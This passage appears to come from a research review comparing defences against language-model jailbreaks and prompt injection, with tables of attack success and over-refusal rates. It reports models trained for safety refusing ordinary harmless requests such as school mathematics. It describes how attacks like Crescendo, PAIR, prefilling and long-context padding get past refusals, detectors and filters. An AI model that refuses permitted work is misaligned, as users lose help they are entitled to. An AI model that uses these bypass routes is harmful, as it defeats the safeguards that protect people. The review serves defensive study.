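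The evidence is worse still in conversation, where human testers succeeded on 87.9% of requests against DERTA, another defence that trains a model to refuse at later points in its reply. There is no matching figure for the undefended model, so DERTA may have helped a little. But shallow alignment seems to explain nearly all of the success of short prefills, some of the success of automated search, and little of the success of attacks through conversation.

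Training a model to refuse more deeply can make it less helpful. Qi and colleagues found only a small drop in general helpfulness, from a 51.8% win rate against a reference model to 49.5%. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, repeated this kind of training on Llama 2 and counted refusals of harmless requests.

| Measure | Before | After, with general harmless examples | After, with matched harmless examples |
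|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0.2% | 51.2% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 7.8% | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| Success of prefilling on harmful requests | 62.4% | 3.3% | 5.8% |

Xue and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to harmless wording in the harmful training examples. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and the model learns to associate these phrases with refusal. To make the matched examples, GPT-4o removed the harmful part of each training request and kept the rest. A set of 248 matched examples worked better than about 22,000 general ones. Reinforcement learning on a version of Llama 3 without refusal training showed the same pattern. Refusals of the harmless JailbreakBench requests rose from 10% to 67% with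 general examples, but only to 18% with matched ones.

The refusal counts come from keyword matching, which can misclassify replies. Still, much of the over-refusal seems to come from the choice of harmless data rather than from deeper refusal.

### Reasoning about policy before answering

If models refuse badly because they respond too quickly, giving them a policy and room to reason about it first should help. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tests this by training two small models to imitate larger models' reasoning about safety. The success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 68% to 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These results differ so much that it is hard to predict how the method would affect a third model.

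The improvement may not come from the reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning, before the model had written any visible thoughts. The probe's balanced accuracy in predicting whether the model would eventually refuse was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

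They also cut each chain of thought short and generated eight final answers from the part that remained. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, the disagreement between them is

4q(1 − q),

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 in every model. A prompt with a 95% chance of refusal would score 0.19, so most outcomes were nearly settled by then.

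Turning on the models' reasoning changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and it never reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. GPT-OSS-20B became more cautious with both harmful and harmless requests, while the other three models became more permissive with both. Ri and colleagues also tested published methods for making models deliberate about safety, and most either had little effect or made the model refuse more requests of both kinds.

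OpenAI reported a better result for its own models. According to the summary in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), deliberative alignment made them more resistant to jailbreaks and reduced over-refusal. OpenAI trained much larger models with far more resources, so both findings could be right. However, *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models varied widely in how often they answered about 1,100 harmless prompts that look harmful. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of them and OpenAI's o1 with far fewer. The models are now old, and the prompts were unusually hard because each had already drawn a refusal from at least one model.

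There is little evidence on whether policy reasoning helps on other attack surfaces. The tests of *PolicyAlign* (2026), another method for training a model on a written policy, cover only single-turn text. In the KU Leuven experiment, the refusal rate of GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about policy, was still 20 points lower when the model had tools and an instruction to use them.

### Deciding before responding

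*ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, accepts that the first tokens matter most and changes what the model writes in them. At each turn, the model assesses what the user wants, writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards the last turn of each training conversation. In one version, the reward depends on whether the written decision matches the conversation's known label. In the other, a judge scores the reply, and the model can also choose to redirect the user safely.

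The training conversations came from five families of attack, including Crescendo. The HarmBench column below uses the same families with new requests. The human-written attacks come from the MHJ dataset, which was not used in training. The last column shows refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming wording.

| Model and training | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, human-written | Harmless requests refused |
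|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 37.5% | 62.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, label reward | 0.5% | 41.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge reward | 1.8% | 28.9% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 47.5% | 77.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, label reward | 2.4% | 24.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, judge reward | 6.4% | 36.9% | 16.8% |

The method almost completely stops the kinds of attack used in its training and roughly halves the success rate of human-written attacks. Over-refusal at least doubles on the first set of harmless requests. On a second, harder set, it rises from 30% to at least 50% for Llama and from 16% to at least 43% for Qwen.

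Most of the safety gain comes from the written decision. Without it, the trained Llama model was less safe against the human-written attacks than the original model, even though it still assessed the user's intent. Forcing the decision to be "refuse" produced a safe reply every time, even before training. This is good evidence that an early commitment controls the rest of the reply, and that assessing intent does little unless the model commits to an answer.

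All of the attacks were fixed scripts, which send their next message even after a refusal, whereas a real Crescendo attacker backs up and rephrases. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that the low success rates may not hold against an attacker who can see the model's replies and knows about the decision step.

### Acting at every token

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested a defence that acts on every token, unlike a system prompt, which sits at the start of the context, or a written decision, which sits at the start of a reply. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that illustrate the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and a similar set based on an ethically neutral handbook about careful work. They used each set to train a small add-on to a model, then subtracted the second add-on from the first to remove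 effects of style and format. None of the training text contained a jailbreak or a harmful request.

One kind of add-on changes the activations h at several layers:

h′ = h + a[f_C(h) − f_K(h)], where f(h) = max(0, w · h + b)v.

C stands for the constitution and K for the control handbook. Training sets w, b and v separately for each, and the operator can adjust the strength a. The correction depends on h, so it can be large at one token and absent at the next. The other kind, a low-rank adapter, slightly changes the attention weights, which also affects every token.

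The long-context test put up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and the attack. Safety instructions in the system prompt worked well without this padding, but they became less effective as the padding grew and eventually did worse than no instructions. The adapters remained effective at every length.

Adding the refusal direction at every token, which involves no constitution, did so too. Over long distances, a defence's effect therefore seems to depend on where it acts rather than on what it contains. The evidence covers only one family of attack, because padding strongly affected the others even without a defence.

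Dialogue was harder. These are approximate attack success rates for Qwen3.5-4B, with the low-rank adapter averaged over three training runs:

| Attack | No defence | Safety system prompt | Refusal direction added | Low-rank adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 75 attempts | 76% | 16% | 24% | 13% |
| PAIR | 44% | 26% | 4% | 3% |
| Crescendo | 99% | 96% | 91% | 75% |
| ActorAttack, another adaptive conversation | 95% | 90% | 88% | 59% |

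Strengthening the refusal direction almost stopped PAIR but barely affected Crescendo, so a weak refusal signal cannot fully explain why conversational attacks work. The adapters did better against Crescendo, though it still succeeded on three-quarters of requests. The directions the activation version learned were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so they evidently strengthen something else that helps in dialogue.

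The low-rank adapter raised refusals on XSTest from 5% to about 24% and cut the share of coding tasks the model solved from 46% to about 25%, a drop that would be unacceptable in many products. The activation version reduced that share by only about 8 points, but its protection varied more between training runs. An operator could limit these side effects by increasing the strength only for suspicious users. PAIR, Crescendo and ActorAttack all adapt to the model's replies, but Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attacks optimised against the adapters.

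### A single-prompt detector in conversation

Some defences try to detect an attack before the model replies. GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts, pairs the input with a word of agreement and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that word more likely. These changes tend to be similar across harmful prompts, so GradSafe compares them with a stored pattern.

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied it to the user's messages in the 537 human-written attack conversations of the MHJ dataset, using Llama 3.1 8B to calculate the scores. They measured the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, where 50% is no better than guessing. This was 98% when the harmless conversations were 183 short, clean ones written by an AI model, but 76% when they were 2,000 real ones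 of similar length to the attacks. A threshold chosen on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones.

Scoring more of the conversation at once made detection worse. Scoring each message separately worked best on the real data, probably because harmless messages dilute the signal from a harmful one. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, even this method did no better than guessing, and scoring longer stretches gave the attacks lower scores than ordinary conversations. In Crescendo, the user's messages resemble innocent ones while the model writes the harmful part, which this detector does not read. The detector failed even though nobody had designed these attacks to evade it.

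### What layers of safeguards add

Suppose 5% of attempts get past a model's refusals, and a filter misses 10% of those. The chance of success per attempt falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the average number of attempts needed rises from 20 to 200. That gives a provider more time to notice and ban the attacker. But the refusals are no stronger, so an attacker who finds a way around the filter still succeeds in 5% of attempts. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested relied on its classifiers in this way.

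Nasr and colleagues measured the extra effort needed for prompt injections against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their median includes only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Filter | Search succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 39% |
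| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard more than tripled the number of queries, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The search also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker would rarely see, so getting past the filters may take more effort in practice. Nasr and colleagues report that combining several filters did not stop their attacks, but they still recommend filters as limited protection against unsophisticated attackers. Automated attacks have also defeated classifiers that companies use to protect their deployed models.

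### Defences by attack surface

Most of these defences have been tested on only one or two attack surfaces, and none has a before-and-after test on harmful requests that a model carries out with tools. In the table, "not tested" means that the studies named in that row did not include the test, though other researchers may have run it.

| Defence | Conversation | Long contexts | Automated search | Tools | Cost to harmless use |
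|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper refusal training (Qi and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, DERTA) | Humans succeeded on 87.9% against DERTA | Not tested | 36.5% to 18.4% | Not tested | JailbreakBench refusals 56% to 92%, or to 39% with matched data |
| Policy reasoning (*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Ri and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | 88% to 68%, and 68% to 18% | Not tested | More over-refusal with most published methods |
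| Decision before reply (*ShallowDefend*) | Human-written scripts: 62% to 29–42%, and 78% to 25–37% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | XSTest refusals 10% to 20–22%, and 7% to 17–26% |
| Low-rank constitutional adapter (Lowet and Kurzeja) | Crescendo 99% to 75% | Held to 65,536 tokens, one attack family | PAIR 44% to 3% | Not tested on harmful requests | XSTest refusals 5% to 24% |
| Circuit breakers (Nasr and colleagues, Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Crescendo 64% to 54% | Not tested | 100% with the defence | Not tested | Not measured |
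| GradSafe detector (Sheta and colleagues) | No better than guessing on Crescendo | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Over 90% of real conversations flagged at one threshold |
| Input filters (Nasr and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested on jailbreaks | Planted instructions only: 100% to 71–94% | Ordinary tasks completed 74% to 39–72% |
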